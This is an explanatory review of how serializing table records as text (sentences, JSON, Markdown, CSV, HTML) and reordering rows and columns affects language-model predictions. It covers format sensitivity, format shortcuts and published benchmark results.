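# Structured records as text: how formatting changes what language models do

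## How does a record become a prompt, and what is a format shortcut?

A large language model takes in text and produces more text, but hospitals, banks and software companies keep much of their information as records in databases and spreadsheets. A *record* is one example in a dataset, such as a patient, a loan application or a row of a table. It consists of *fields*, each a name with its value, such as "age: 61". Before a language model can process a record, someone has to write it out as text, which is called *serialization*. The values go into a *template*, which sets the wording, punctuation and order. The finished text, usually with a question attached, is the *prompt*.

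Serialization both removes information from a record and adds to it. Wu, Ritter and Xu (2025) point out in *Tabular Data Understanding with LLMs* that flattening a two-dimensional table into one-dimensional input often destroys information about its structure, and that even tables in the same nominal format can differ greatly in their internal layout. Serialization also adds words, punctuation, an order and a length that were not in the data. These additions are easier to overlook, but a model's answer may depend on them.

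### One patient, five texts

A hypothetical patient has just arrived at an emergency department. Her record has five fields for age, sex, heart rate, lactate and temperature, but the lactate value is missing. Lactate is a substance in the blood that doctors often measure when they suspect a severe infection. The hospital wants a model to predict whether she will need intensive care within two days, and the true answer is her *label*.

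Here is the record in a sentence template:

```
The age is 61. The sex is female. The heart rate is 112. The lactate is missing. The temperature is 38.4.
```

As a key-value list:

```
age: 61
sex: female
heart rate: 112
temperature: 38.4
```

As JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data:

```
{"age": 61, "sex": "female", "heart rate": 112, "lactate": null, "temperature": 38.4}
```

As a row of a Markdown table, a format common on the web:

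```
| age | sex | heart rate | lactate | temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 61 | female | 112 | N/A | 38.4 |
```

And as CSV, or comma-separated values:

```
age,sex,heart rate,lactate,temperature
61,female,112,,38.4
```

The table below compares them. The last column assumes that the next patient's values have the same lengths, and neither count includes line breaks.

| Format | Field names | Missing lactate | Characters, first patient | Characters, each further patient |
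|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | repeated for every patient | "missing" | 105 | 105 |
| Key-value list | repeated for every patient | line left out | 50 | 50 |
| JSON | repeated for every patient | null | 85 | 85 |
| Markdown | once, at the top | "N/A" | 115 | 34 |
| CSV | once, at the top | nothing between two commas | 57 | 19 |

Markdown is the longest format for a single patient record but one of the shortest for a thousand. *TQA-Bench* (2024), a test of question answering over several tables, reports how many tokens (the units in which models process text) the same databases take up in each format. The largest came to about 29,000 tokens in CSV, 42,000 in Markdown and 45,000 in JSON, and HTML needed nearly three times as many as CSV.

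The person who writes the template also chooses words. Hegselmann, Buendia and colleagues (2022) used the sentence template above in *TabLLM*, an early study of language models as classifiers of table rows. They rewrote a field name for weekly hours, which contained underscores, in plain English and changed the value "private" to "private sector employee". For their plain list of fields, they fixed an arbitrary order. Our patient's five fields can be listed in 120 orders, and her record gives no reason to prefer any of them.

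Deciding how to write a missing value takes the most care. "N/A" can mean "not available" or "not applicable", which are different facts, and an empty space between two commas does not show why the value is missing. *NANO* (2026), a method for tables with gaps, starts from the same distinction between unknown values and fields that do not apply. For the health-data standard FHIR, HL7's *ValueSet data-absent-reason* (2025) lists fifteen codes for why a value is absent, including that the source did not know, that the patient declined to answer, and that nobody performed the test.

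When a record is missing a value, some designers leave the field out of the prompt, as *JoLT* (2025) does. Others write a filler sentence in its place. Ono and Lee (2024), in *Text Serialization and Their Relationship with the Conventional Paradigms*, compared omitting the field with using two fillers, one irrelevant to the prediction task and one related to it. Both fillers changed the model's class scores considerably, so Ono and Lee advise caution with such sentences.

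### How a table acquires an order

A language model receives its input as *tokens*, chunks of text that may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. *Robustness is Important* (Liu, Yang and Adomavicius, 2025) gives the example of the number 0.1875, which OpenAI's GPT-4o produces as four tokens: "0", ".", "187" and "5". Most current models work from left to right, generating one token at a time, and can use only earlier tokens when processing each one. In the sentence version of our patient, the model therefore processes her age without her temperature, but processes her temperature using everything else. If the fields were reversed, it would process her temperature without her age.

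The rows and columns of a table have no inherent order. A hospital that sorts its patients by surname instead of by arrival has the same patients. *The Power of Order* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch between tables, which keep their information under any reordering of rows and columns, and the models that process them, which are sensitive to order by construction. A table with eight columns and eight rows of data has 8! × 8!, or about 1.6 billion, equivalent layouts, and the prompt contains only one of them.

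Bray (2017), in *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*, defines a JSON object as an unordered collection of names and values, and in effect recommends that software not depend on their order. An ordinary program can discard the text's arrangement after parsing it, but a language model receives that arrangement as part of its input.

The order of values can also show what they mean. Shafranovich (2005), in *Common Format and MIME Type for CSV Files*, makes the header line optional and says every line should have the same number of fields, which is why the missing lactate leaves two commas side by side. In the CSV version, 112 is a heart rate only because it is third in its line and "heart rate" is third in the line above. This is easy to follow with five fields. Ma, Chithanar and colleagues (2026), in *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models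 Preserve*, gave small language models invented tables with 4 rows and 64 columns, written row by row with the column names once at the top. The models had to find the row with a given value and return its entry in another named column. One model, Qwen Coder 3B, answered from the correct row in 69% of prompts and from the correct column in 4%. It could mostly keep a row together because the row's values were next to each other in the text, but it mostly lost track of which name belonged to which position.

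General-purpose language models are not guaranteed to give the same output when a table's columns are reordered. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examines models built specifically for tables. One of them, Mitra, has no representation of column position, so reordering the columns cannot change its output.

### Prompting, examples and fine-tuning

How much a model can learn about a template depends on how people use the model. In *zero-shot prompting*, the model gets the serialized record and a question, without any solved examples. *In-context learning* adds labelled examples to the prompt, such as ten earlier patients and whether each needed intensive care, without changing the model's weights (its internal numerical settings). *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on labelled examples, which changes the weights.

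Hegselmann and colleagues used zero-shot prompting and fine-tuning on insurance claims, where one task was to predict which patients over 70 were near the end of life. They measured success by *AUC*, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Their model reached 0.70 with no labelled patients, 0.78 after fine-tuning on 64, and 0.81 after fine-tuning on 4,096. The gap between in-context learning and fine-tuning can be much wider on purely numerical data. In the synthetic task of Liu and colleagues, always guessing the average gave an average error of 1.53. GPT-4o-mini's error was 0.92 with ten examples in the prompt, about the same with 500, and 0.12 after fine-tuning on 4,000.

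Those gains come from labelled data in a particular format. A model given our patient's record zero-shot has no information about how this hospital's formatting relates to its patients' outcomes. Fine-tuning on thousands of the hospital's records provides plenty of that information, even if nobody intended it to.

### When should two texts get the same answer?

Write *r* for a record, *s* and *s′* for two ways of serializing it, and *f* for the model. If both texts carry the same data, and the question is about the data, then

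f(s(r)) = f(s′(r)).

This is the *invariance requirement*. *TabXLLM* (2025) states a version for columns alone, in which reordering a record's columns never changes its true label. The idea is much older than language models. In 1970, Codd's *A Relational Model of Data for Large Shared Data Banks* proposed the design behind most modern databases, partly so that programs would keep working when the representation of the data changed.

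Many language models pick their tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The equation then has to hold for the probabilities of the answers, and a single disagreement between two formats is only weak evidence that it fails.

A *meaning-preserving change* alters the text but leaves the data and the correct answer the same. Reordering our patient's fields is one example, but other cases are less clear. Liu and colleagues count five changes as irrelevant to their task: new variable names, a new column order, a new order of examples, JSON in place of sentences, and rounding from 15 decimal digits to 10. They concede that rounding removes information, though far too little to matter for their measurements. Renaming is harmless in their task because the variables were invented numbers called X0 to X9. If we renamed our patient's "lactate" field to "X3", however,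 the model could no longer use whatever it had learned about lactate from medical text.

Order sometimes carries information too. If the hospital later measures lactate twice and gets 4.1 and then 2.0, the patient is probably recovering. The same readings in the opposite order suggest that she is getting worse, so a serialization without timestamps must keep them in sequence. A question about "the last row" also depends on the layout. Such questions are rare in the usual tests of table question answering. Dong and colleagues put them at around 1% and filtered them out.

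Missing values are the hardest exception. A lactate value may be missing because the doctor looked at the patient and saw no reason to order the test, which is mild evidence that she is well, or because the laboratory's computer failed, which is not evidence about her health. If the database holds the reason, "lactate: not ordered" and "lactate: missing" are not two serializations of the same record, because the second omits a fact. If the database holds only a blank, "not ordered" adds a claim that the record doesn't support. Anyone judging whether a model was wrong to respond to such a change therefore needs to know what the record contained.

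### Sensitivity is one thing, a shortcut another

*Format sensitivity* is the change in a model's output caused by changing a prompt's format but not its meaning, beyond the variation from repeating the same prompt. Liu and colleagues measured it as the percentage change in average error, and repeated their runs to see how much of that change was chance. However, the average can stay the same while individual predictions change. If a model makes yes-or-no predictions for 100 patients and gets 20 wrong with JSON and a different 20 wrong with CSV, its accuracy is 80% both times, but its prediction has changed for 40 patients. The *flip rate* is the share of records whose predicted class or decision changes with the format, which is 40% in this example.

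A *format shortcut* is a feature of the presentation that predicts the label in the training data and that the model uses instead of the content. The general idea comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more challenging conditions. In one of its examples, a system that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal marker in the image. This helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had higher rates of the disease than others.

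Our patient's record could be read by a text version of that system. Suppose a model is fine-tuned on 2,000 patients from two hospitals. Half come from a referral centre, where 40% of patients need intensive care and the software exports JSON. The other half come from a small local hospital, where 5% need intensive care and the software exports key-value lists. A rule that predicts intensive care whenever the text opens with a curly bracket would have an AUC of 0.75 on these patients, without using heart rates or temperatures.

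If the model has learned this rule, a test on new patients from the same two hospitals will not reveal it, since the bracket predicts the label there just as well. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that data of the same kind as the training data cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule. Shuffling the fields inside each record will not reveal the rule either, because the bracket stays where it was. The predictions stay the same, and the model looks robust. Only a test that removes or swaps the cue, such as rewriting a referral patient's JSON as a list, would change the prediction.

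A model can also be sensitive to format without having a format shortcut. A zero-shot model might predict yes for our patient when her record is written as sentences and no when it is CSV, while predictions for other patients flip the opposite way and neither format is tied to either outcome. This sensitivity is still bad for the patient, but it isn't a shortcut, because the model's errors follow no association between format and label.

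A cue can exist in the records without a model using it. The bracket's AUC of 0.75 is calculated from the 2,000 records alone, without a model. A model trained on them might still rely on heart rate and temperature if those predict better. The same caution applies to cues that don't come from formatting, such as the traces that record-keeping habits leave in real medical data.

### Length as a burden and as a cue

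Length can affect results in two ways, which call for different tests. The first is length as a *burden*. Long inputs are harder to process, and a wordy template makes this worse. The model that Hegselmann and colleagues fine-tuned accepted only 1,024 tokens, roughly 400 words, so they had to select which of a patient's conditions to include, and they suspect that the lost information eventually reduced accuracy. In *Large Language Models (LLMs) on Tabular Data*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2024) report a finding that GPT-3, an older model, fell to random guessing on tables beyond 1,000 tokens. Input limits are now much larger, but *MMTU* (2025), a large collection of table tasks, still found long tables a significant challenge.

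Length can also be a *cue*. A patient with several chronic illnesses has more visits, tests and diagnoses than a healthy one, and so a longer record. A model could learn to predict intensive care from the amount of text. On ordinary test data, this cue may raise accuracy, whereas the burden of length lowers it. The two effects can cancel out in an average.

To help distinguish whether length is a learned cue or only makes records harder for the model to process, we can rewrite our patient's record in a wordier template, with the same five fields and no new facts. If length only makes processing harder, the model should make more mistakes on the padded records, in either direction. If the model has learned length as a cue, the extra words should push its predictions towards intensive care for both healthy and sick patients.

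## Does it matter whether a table is given as sentences, JSON, Markdown or HTML?

Since at least 2022, researchers have tested whether format matters by writing the same records in several formats and scoring a model on each. The best-scoring format has varied among sentences, HTML, JSON, Markdown and a snippet of Python code. On average, recent models usually do about equally well with any sensible format. Larger gaps tend to appear with weaker models, bigger tables, and formats that leave something out.

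### Sentences or a list?

Hegselmann and colleagues compared nine serializations in 2022, mostly using T0, an 11-billion-parameter model. Two were the sentence template and the plain list from the previous section. A language model wrote the text for three others. The other four were lists they had shortened or deliberately damaged to find out which parts T0 was using.

The table gives average AUCs for six of these serializations over nine public datasets, with tasks such as predicting a person's income bracket or whether a patient has diabetes. The last two columns are for models fine-tuned on 8 or 256 labelled examples.

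| Serialization | No examples | 8 examples | 256 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| List | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Text written by GPT-3 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| List without field names | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| List with field names swapped | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| List with values swapped | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.79 |

Without examples, sentences beat the list by about 0.02 on average, which Hegselmann and colleagues attribute to sentences being closer to the text that T0 was trained on. The lead was 0.05 on the income data, but the list did better on a dataset of board-game positions. With eight examples, the averages differed by only about 0.002, so a few examples may be enough for a model to adjust to a template. But Hegselmann and colleagues tested each fine-tuned model only on the template it was trained on, so a model trained on sentences might still do badly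 on a list.

The swapped field names test whether T0 uses the names at all. Every record had the same wrong pairing, so a patient's age might always appear under "blood pressure". Without examples, T0 then did little better than chance on average, and on a dataset about buying cars its AUC fell from 0.79 to 0.39. T0 was therefore using the names and their pairing with the values. After fine-tuning on 256 examples, it did almost as well with the swapped names as with the correct ones. This suggests that the choice between two reasonable templates matters little after fine-tuning. It also shows that fine-tuning can attach a meaning to almost any regular feature of the text, even one that makes no sense.

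On the insurance claims, the ranking reversed, even though the model and the two templates were the same. Without examples, the list beat sentences on all three tasks by 0.05 to 0.07, more than twice the average gap on the public datasets, though each setting was run only once.

When language models wrote the serializations, they made things up and left out facts. GPT-3 added "this car is a good choice" to some of the car records, when the task was to judge whether the car was worth buying, so the prompt suggested an answer that wasn't in the data. Smaller models did worse. One record described a 69-year-old retired bank customer, and T0's version of it began with a retired soldier showing off his tattoos. Even after fine-tuning on all the car training data, T0 reached an AUC of 0.96 with GPT-3's text, compared with 1.00 with either template.

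### HTML wins, then loses

*Table Meets LLM*, an influential study by Sui and colleagues, tested how well models find information in a whole table, which is a different job from predicting an outcome from one row. Microsoft summarises it in *Improving LLM understanding of structured data and exploring advanced prompting methods*. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 seven simple tasks, such as counting rows and columns, spotting merged cells, and returning the value in a particular cell. HTML beat formats that use separators, such as CSV, by 6.76%, but the best overall accuracy with any format was only 65.43%.

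HTML did not lead in a similar test. In *Tabular Representation, Noisy Operators, and Impacts on Table Structure Understanding Tasks*, Singha, Cambronero and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 tables from seven public datasets in eight formats. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of those formats. The final column also includes a fourth task, naming a column's data type, which GPT-3 did well in every format.

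| Format | Find the value at a given position | Find the column with a given value | Find the row with a given value | All four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 68 | 73 | 83 | 80 |
| JSON | 71 | 65 | 79 | 78 |
| CSV | 66 | 64 | 78 | 76 |
| HTML | 59 | 80 | 52 | 71 |
| Markdown | 49 | 61 | 73 | 67 |

HTML was the best of the eight formats for finding columns and the worst for finding rows, so its overall score depends on how many questions of each kind the researchers asked.

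The ranking of formats changed again when the tables were untidy. When Singha and colleagues renamed the columns "col_0", "col_1" and so on, accuracy at finding columns rose from 65% to 90% with JSON and fell from 80% to 44% with HTML. Bad headers are common in practice. Of the Excel files people imported with one Microsoft tool, 21% had no headers.

The HTML prompts also contained less of the data. GPT-3 accepted about 4,000 tokens, and HTML uses so many that its prompts sometimes held only about half as many rows as prompts in other formats. HTML's poor score for finding rows is more surprising given that there were fewer rows to search, and the comparison is not strictly between two versions of the same table.

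Singha and colleagues suggest that JSON and Python code did well because they keep related things together. JSON repeats the column names in every row, and their Python format put each column in its own list. The advantage was larger when GPT-3 had to rewrite whole tables, for example by turning rows into columns. On a score out of 100 for correctly placed values, Python code got 99, JSON 95 and Markdown 36. These differences are large, but they come from a model that is now several generations old.

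### Column names matter more than punctuation

Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, returned to predicting outcomes from single rows. Their benchmark, TabLens, compares five formats: a plain list, Markdown, HTML, and versions of the list and the Markdown table with the column names *masked*, meaning replaced by placeholders such as x1 and x2. They ran GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-14B without examples on 32 datasets, and ranked the five formats on each dataset from 1 (highest AUC) to 5. These are the average ranks:

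| Format | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Markdown | 2.19 | 2.91 |
| HTML | 2.62 | 2.38 |
| List | 2.75 | 2.56 |
| List, names masked | 3.62 | 3.81 |
| Markdown, names masked | 3.81 | 3.31 |

Grushina and colleagues describe the gap between the best and worst formats as 1.0 to 1.5 rank positions, although their averages give 1.62 for GPT-4o-mini and 1.43 for Qwen3-14B. For both models, the worst format is one that masks names. Masking removes information, so most of the gap comes from the missing names and is little evidence of how notation affects results.

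The three formats that keep the names differ by only about half a rank, and their order differs between the two models. Markdown comes first of the three for GPT-4o-mini and last for Qwen3-14B. Chance alone would produce a gap of about this size. If all five formats were equally good and their ranks on the 32 datasets were random, the best and worst average ranks among any three would still be expected to differ by 0.47.

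Ranks do not show how much format changes accuracy, but a separate experiment on 24 of the datasets provides a comparison. When the prompt already described the task, adding the real column names raised AUC by 0.07 to 0.09 for the four larger models and by 0.03 for the smallest. Adding both the names and the description raised AUC by 0.10 to 0.14 for most of the larger models. Grushina and colleagues report that format made a consistently smaller difference than this, and they call format a secondary factor.

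As with T0, examples made GPT-4o-mini less dependent on the wording. Names and description together added 0.10 without examples but only 0.03 with 64 examples in the prompt. These examples did not change the model's weights, so a model can adapt without fine-tuning.

### Harder tables and stronger models

Much recent work compares HTML with Markdown. HTML can represent merged cells and several levels of headers, which Markdown flattens, so HTML should have an advantage on complicated tables.

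The clearest test on strong models is *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a benchmark from the software company Databricks. Its 133 questions are about almost a century of US Treasury bulletins, which have 89,000 pages and many complicated tables. Agents had to find the relevant documents and calculate an answer. Seven of the 11 agents did better with HTML than with Markdown, but the differences were "generally modest". GPT and Gemini models tended to do better with HTML, and results for Claude models were mixed. Seven out of 11 is weak evidence for HTML, since 11 coin tosses would give at least seven heads 27% of the time.

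Agents using the flagship models of March 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answered only 34.1% of the questions correctly on average, which left plenty of room for a better format to help. Better extraction of the documents' contents, using Databricks' own tool, raised the agents' scores by an average of 16.1% relative to their previous results. For scanned tables, extracting the numbers correctly may matter more than the format used to present them.

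Two other studies found that Markdown uses fewer tokens than HTML with little loss of accuracy. In *TeleTables* (2026), which tested models on telecommunications tables, HTML gave most models their best results, but Markdown was competitive and used 42% fewer tokens. Llama models did slightly better with Markdown, possibly because their training data contained more of it. In *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026), which used long documents with several tables, Markdown with flattened headers needed 8 to 17% fewer tokens than HTML. Depending on the model, accuracy with Markdown ranged from 0.7 points lower to 1.2 points higher than with HTML on one dataset, and from 0.5 points lower to 4.7 points higher on the other.

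*LTEM* (2026) compares six formats on five models, with three runs of each. It also proposes one of the six, an extended version of Markdown, so its favorable claims about that format call for some caution. On controlled tables, the new format and HTML were about equally accurate, while some models struggled particularly with LaTeX, a typesetting language. With CSV, answers were exactly correct 81% of the time, and the table took an average of only 149 tokens. On HiTab, a set of tables with nested headers, accuracy fell in every format and the ranking of formats depended more on the data.

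All of these studies change the notation but keep the table's structure. *Same Content, Different Representations* (Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani, 2026) changes the structure instead, presenting each table both with separate, typed columns and with some columns merged into free text. In one example, a student named Bob has a score of 78 and a grade of C in separate columns, and the merged version says that he "Scored 78 with C, needs improvement". A database query can easily select scores below 80 from the first version but not the second, whereas a language model can handle either, at least in principle.

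Keeping the content fixed is harder with this kind of change than when swapping JSON for Markdown. In the same illustration, another student, Alice, has a score of 92 and an A. Her merged entry mentions the A and an excellent performance but omits the 92. If a model then failed to report her score, the rewriting would be at fault. Zhang and colleagues separate their results by table size, whether a question needs several tables, and question complexity, so readers can see where structure matters most.

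### Why the rankings conflict

The main reason is that the studies test different skills. To predict whether our patient needs intensive care, a model has to relate five values to what it has learned about medicine. All five formats in the previous section show clearly which value is her heart rate, so the choice of format makes little difference. To find the 300th patient's heart rate in a table of a thousand, a model mostly has to keep track of positions, which the format can make easier or harder.

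Even for questions about whole tables, the best format depends on the question. *TABQAWORLD* (2026) found that JSON was slightly ahead of Markdown and LaTeX overall. JSON did better on lookups, where it helps to have the column name next to each value, but worse on calculations that go through several rows in order, because the repeated names put more text between the numbers. *Talking with Tables for Better LLM Factual Data Interactions* (2024) compared the same facts as tables, templated text, JSON and knowledge graphs (networks of linked facts). For data-analysis requests with several conditions, tables gave the most accurate results and used the fewest tokens. This is consistent with T0 doing slightly better with sentences, since T0 was predicting from a single row.

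Table size also affects the result, so findings from small tables may not carry over to large ones. The small model, for example, lost track of the column names in Ma and colleagues' 64-column tables. Zhou, Mesgar and colleagues (2025) compared tables as text with tables as images and found that the best combination of representation and model varied with table size and the complexity of the question.

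Researchers comparing formats can give each one the same rows, which makes the prompts differ in length, or the same number of tokens, which makes them hold different amounts of data. In the previous section, each patient after the first took 85 characters in JSON and 19 in CSV, so a limit of 8,500 characters would fit 100 patients in JSON and about 445 in CSV. The JSON prompt would leave out the 300th patient, so a model couldn't answer a question about that patient however well it handles JSON. Someone working with a strict token limit needs to know this, but it isn't evidence that models handle JSON badly.

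Stronger models seem to depend less on format, though the evidence is indirect. *TeleTables* put the same table into the prompt twice, as JSON and as Markdown. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, by 5.2 points but made almost no difference to larger models. Capability probably doesn't explain everything, since GPT, Llama and Claude models do best with different formats. Microsoft also reports that the gaps between input designs persisted when Sui and colleagues moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

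The format with the best average rank may not have the best average score. Suppose Markdown beats HTML by 0.001 AUC on 20 datasets and loses by 0.05 on the other 12. Markdown has the better average rank, but HTML's average AUC is about 0.02 higher. Counting wins can give yet another ordering. For GPT-4o-mini in TabLens, the plain list came first on 34% of datasets, more than any other format, yet it had the worst average rank of the three formats with column names.

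### What an average can show about shortcuts

A repeatable gap in scores between two formats is evidence of format sensitivity, and a hospital can use it to choose the format that is likely to work better. It is not evidence of a format shortcut, because researchers in these comparisons score the model with every test record in one format, then again with every record in another. Within each test, sick and healthy patients' records have the same format, so the model can't use format to tell them apart.

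The absence of a gap doesn't rule out a shortcut either. The earlier model that predicts intensive care whenever a record opens with a curly bracket will predict it for every test patient if we write all the records as JSON, and for none if we write them all as lists. Its AUC is 0.5 in both cases, so the average difference between the formats is zero even though every prediction has changed.

A partial shortcut can be even harder to notice. Suppose a model uses heart rate and lactate sensibly, but adds 0.2 to its risk score for any record in JSON. Our patient might score 0.4 as a list and 0.6 as JSON, which would put her on different sides of a cutoff at 0.5. But the model could have an AUC of 0.85 in both formats, because AUC depends only on the order of patients' scores, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the order. Hegselmann and colleagues and Grushina and colleagues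 both measured AUC, so their averages would miss such a shift.

Another problem with TabLens is that it replaces any AUC below 0.5 with 1 minus that AUC. Grushina and colleagues give the standard reason, that someone could reverse the model's predictions, but knowing that they need reversing takes labelled data, which a zero-shot user may not have. The rule can also make a harmful change of format look helpful. In Hegselmann and colleagues' study, T0 had an AUC of 0.54 on the heart-disease data with correct sentences and 0.23 with swapped values. The TabLens rule would turn the 0.23 into 0.77.

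## Does the order of rows and columns change the answer?

The order of fields in each record and the order of records in a table can both change a language model's answer. In a test from October 2026, shuffling or reversing the columns changed between 15% and 23% of models' decisions about individual records. Average accuracy fell by more than 40% in one experiment but did not measurably change in another. Order seems to matter less when a model analyses the table by writing code.

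"Order" can mean the order of the fields in our patient's record, of the labelled examples in a prompt, or of the rows in a table that a model has to search. Results for one of these may not apply to the others.

### A task where order cannot matter

Liu and colleagues built a task in which order is irrelevant by construction. Each case has ten input numbers, X0 to X9. They multiplied each input by a fixed coefficient between 0 and 1, added up the results, and included a little random noise ε:

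Y = β₀X₀ + β₁X₁ + … + β₉X₉ + ε

The researchers generated 4,000 training cases and 1,000 test cases, and models had to predict Y for the test cases. The data was new, so no model could have seen it before. The task is also easy for standard statistical methods. Linear regression had an average error of 0.08, about as low as the noise allows.

The researchers then made their five irrelevant changes. They renamed "X0" to "First_Variable" and so on, and changed the row order by reversing the examples in the prompt. For the fine-tuned model, they changed the order of the training cases by using a different random seed. If E is the average error, their measure is

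sensitivity = |E before − E after| / E before × 100%.

The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini when the inputs came from a bell curve.

| Change | 10 examples | 20 examples | 500 examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable names | 26% | 28% | 29% | 2.2% |
| Column order | 3.5% | 0.08% | 12% | 0.07% |
| Number of digits | 1.6% | 5.7% | 0.3% | 0.07% |
| JSON | 5.7% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 24% |
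| Row order | 34% | 26% | 9.8% | 5.1% |

The largest effect came from renaming the variables in a second version of the task, where the inputs came from a skewed distribution. With ten examples in the prompt, the error changed by 82%. The formula doesn't show whether the error rose or fell, but a rise is much more likely. It would take the error from 0.87 to 1.59, the same as always guessing the average. Reversing the ten examples raised the error almost as much, from 0.87 to 1.48, so GPT-4o-mini lost most of the benefit of having examples.

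The 24% change for JSON after fine-tuning is smaller in absolute terms than the 5.7% change with ten examples in the prompt. The fine-tuned model's error was only 0.12 to begin with, so 24% of it is about 0.03, while the 5.7% change is about 0.05.

The near-zero figures can mislead in the other direction. Even with randomness set to zero, GPT-4o-mini can give slightly different answers to the same prompt, so Liu and colleagues ran every setting a second time unchanged. For each test case, they compared the difference between the two identical runs with the difference after an irrelevant change. The irrelevant change made the larger difference on average, at the 0.001 significance level, in all but two settings. Both exceptions involved the fine-tuned model with bell-curve inputs, one for renaming and one for rounding.

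Shuffling the columns changed the fine-tuned model's average error by only 0.07%, but it changed individual predictions by more than a rerun did. Some predictions must have improved while others got worse, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the average.

Some ordinary statistical methods, such as random forests, also depend slightly on order. A random forest averages many decision trees grown from random parts of the data. Over 100 simulated datasets, reordering the rows changed its error by 0.15% on average, and reordering the columns changed it by 0.01%. Changing only the random seed changed the error by 0.14%, about as much as reordering the rows.

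These experiments show that GPT-4o-mini was sensitive to order, but they are weak evidence of how sensitive models are in general. Each percentage for GPT-4o-mini comes from one dataset, and the percentages follow no clear pattern. More examples reduced the effect of row order but not of column order. Combining changes did not add their effects together. With skewed inputs, shuffling the columns changed the fine-tuned model's error by 3.2%, but shuffling them and switching to JSON changed it by only 0.3%. The open model Llama-3-8B was much less sensitive to new names than GPT-4o-mini, with its error changing by 3% at most. The largest change in its error from any test was 10%, which occurred with column order at 20 examples and with row order at ten.

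Ten examples are also barely enough to determine ten coefficients, so a model has to rely partly on something other than the data, which may include the order of the prompt.

### Telling the model to ignore order

Liu and colleagues tried to reduce the effect of order by telling the model, in a sentence after the examples, that the examples were in no particular order. The table shows GPT-4o-mini's average error with skewed inputs.

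| Prompt | 10 examples | 20 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Reversed | 1.48 | 1.02 | 0.80 |
| Reversed, with the instruction | 1.26 | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The instruction recovered about a third of the lost accuracy with ten examples and about half with 20, but with 500 it slightly increased the error. Liu and colleagues conclude that prompting cannot solve the problem. The results show that this one-sentence instruction was not enough, but the comparison lacks a fourth prompt that combines the instruction with the original order. Without it, we can't tell whether the instruction made GPT-4o-mini less sensitive to order or changed its predictions in both orders.

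### A model built for tables

TabPFN, a model designed for prediction from tables, processes each cell in relation to the rest of its row and column, partly so that order will matter less. Liu and colleagues tested it on 100 simulated datasets. With ten training examples, reordering the columns changed its error by 2.8% on average, and reordering the rows changed it by 0.8%. With all 4,000 training examples, the changes were 0.75% and 0.2%.

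Liu and colleagues argue that even these small changes are disqualifying, and compare TabPFN to a calculator whose total depends on the order in which you enter the numbers. The complaint is fair for a tool that is supposed to apply a fixed procedure. But 0.2% of TabPFN's average error is less than 0.0002, while the noise in the data contributes about 0.08. Individual predictions may have changed more than the average did, but someone choosing a tool for this task would have little reason to reject TabPFN over row order.

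### Random order and the worst order

Dong and colleagues studied questions about whole tables and looked for the row and column order that most harms the answers. The data rows and columns could be in any order, as long as the header stayed at the top and every value stayed with its row and its column name. The questions came from three public datasets: WTQ, which uses Wikipedia tables, TATQA, which uses financial reports, and FeTaQA. The tables were small, averaging 10 to 12 rows and four or five columns.

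Trying every arrangement of even a small table would take too long, so they developed a search that uses the model's own internal calculations:

1. Give each row a set of weights over the possible positions, so that a row might be 60% in first place and 40% in fifth. Do the same for the columns.
2. Put this blurred table through the model and calculate how probable the model makes the correct answer.
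3. Work out how a small change to each weight would affect that probability, and adjust the weights to make the correct answer less likely. A penalty for blurring pushes every weight towards 0 or 1.
4. After 20 rounds, switch to the nearest real arrangement and ask the model the question.

The search takes about ten seconds per question on one A100 chip. It requires access to a model's weights, so Dong and colleagues could not use it on GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5. On those models, they tried random arrangements, simple reversals, and an evolutionary search, which repeatedly modifies the most damaging arrangements found so far.

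Gemini 2.5 scored every answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a reference answer, without seeing the table. On a sample of 500 questions, its scores had a correlation of about 0.85 with those of human raters. These are the average scores on WTQ:

| Arrangement | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Rows reversed | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
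| Columns reversed | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| One random order | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Worst of 20 random orders | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Worst order found by the search | 0.22 | 0.26 | not tested | not tested |

A random order lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by two-thirds as much as the search did, so scores can fall even when nobody is trying to fool the model. On TATQA, a random order lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 0.49 to 0.28 and GPT-4o's from 0.96 to 0.68. On FeTaQA, GPT-4o's score fell only from 0.94 to 0.90.

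A random order gives worse results on average than the original, although neither is more correct. No order had any special status in Liu and colleagues' invented data, but people who make real tables tend to put names in the first column and sort rows by date or rank. A model trained on many such tables may do best when a new one is arranged the same way. It may also have seen the original Wikipedia tables during training.

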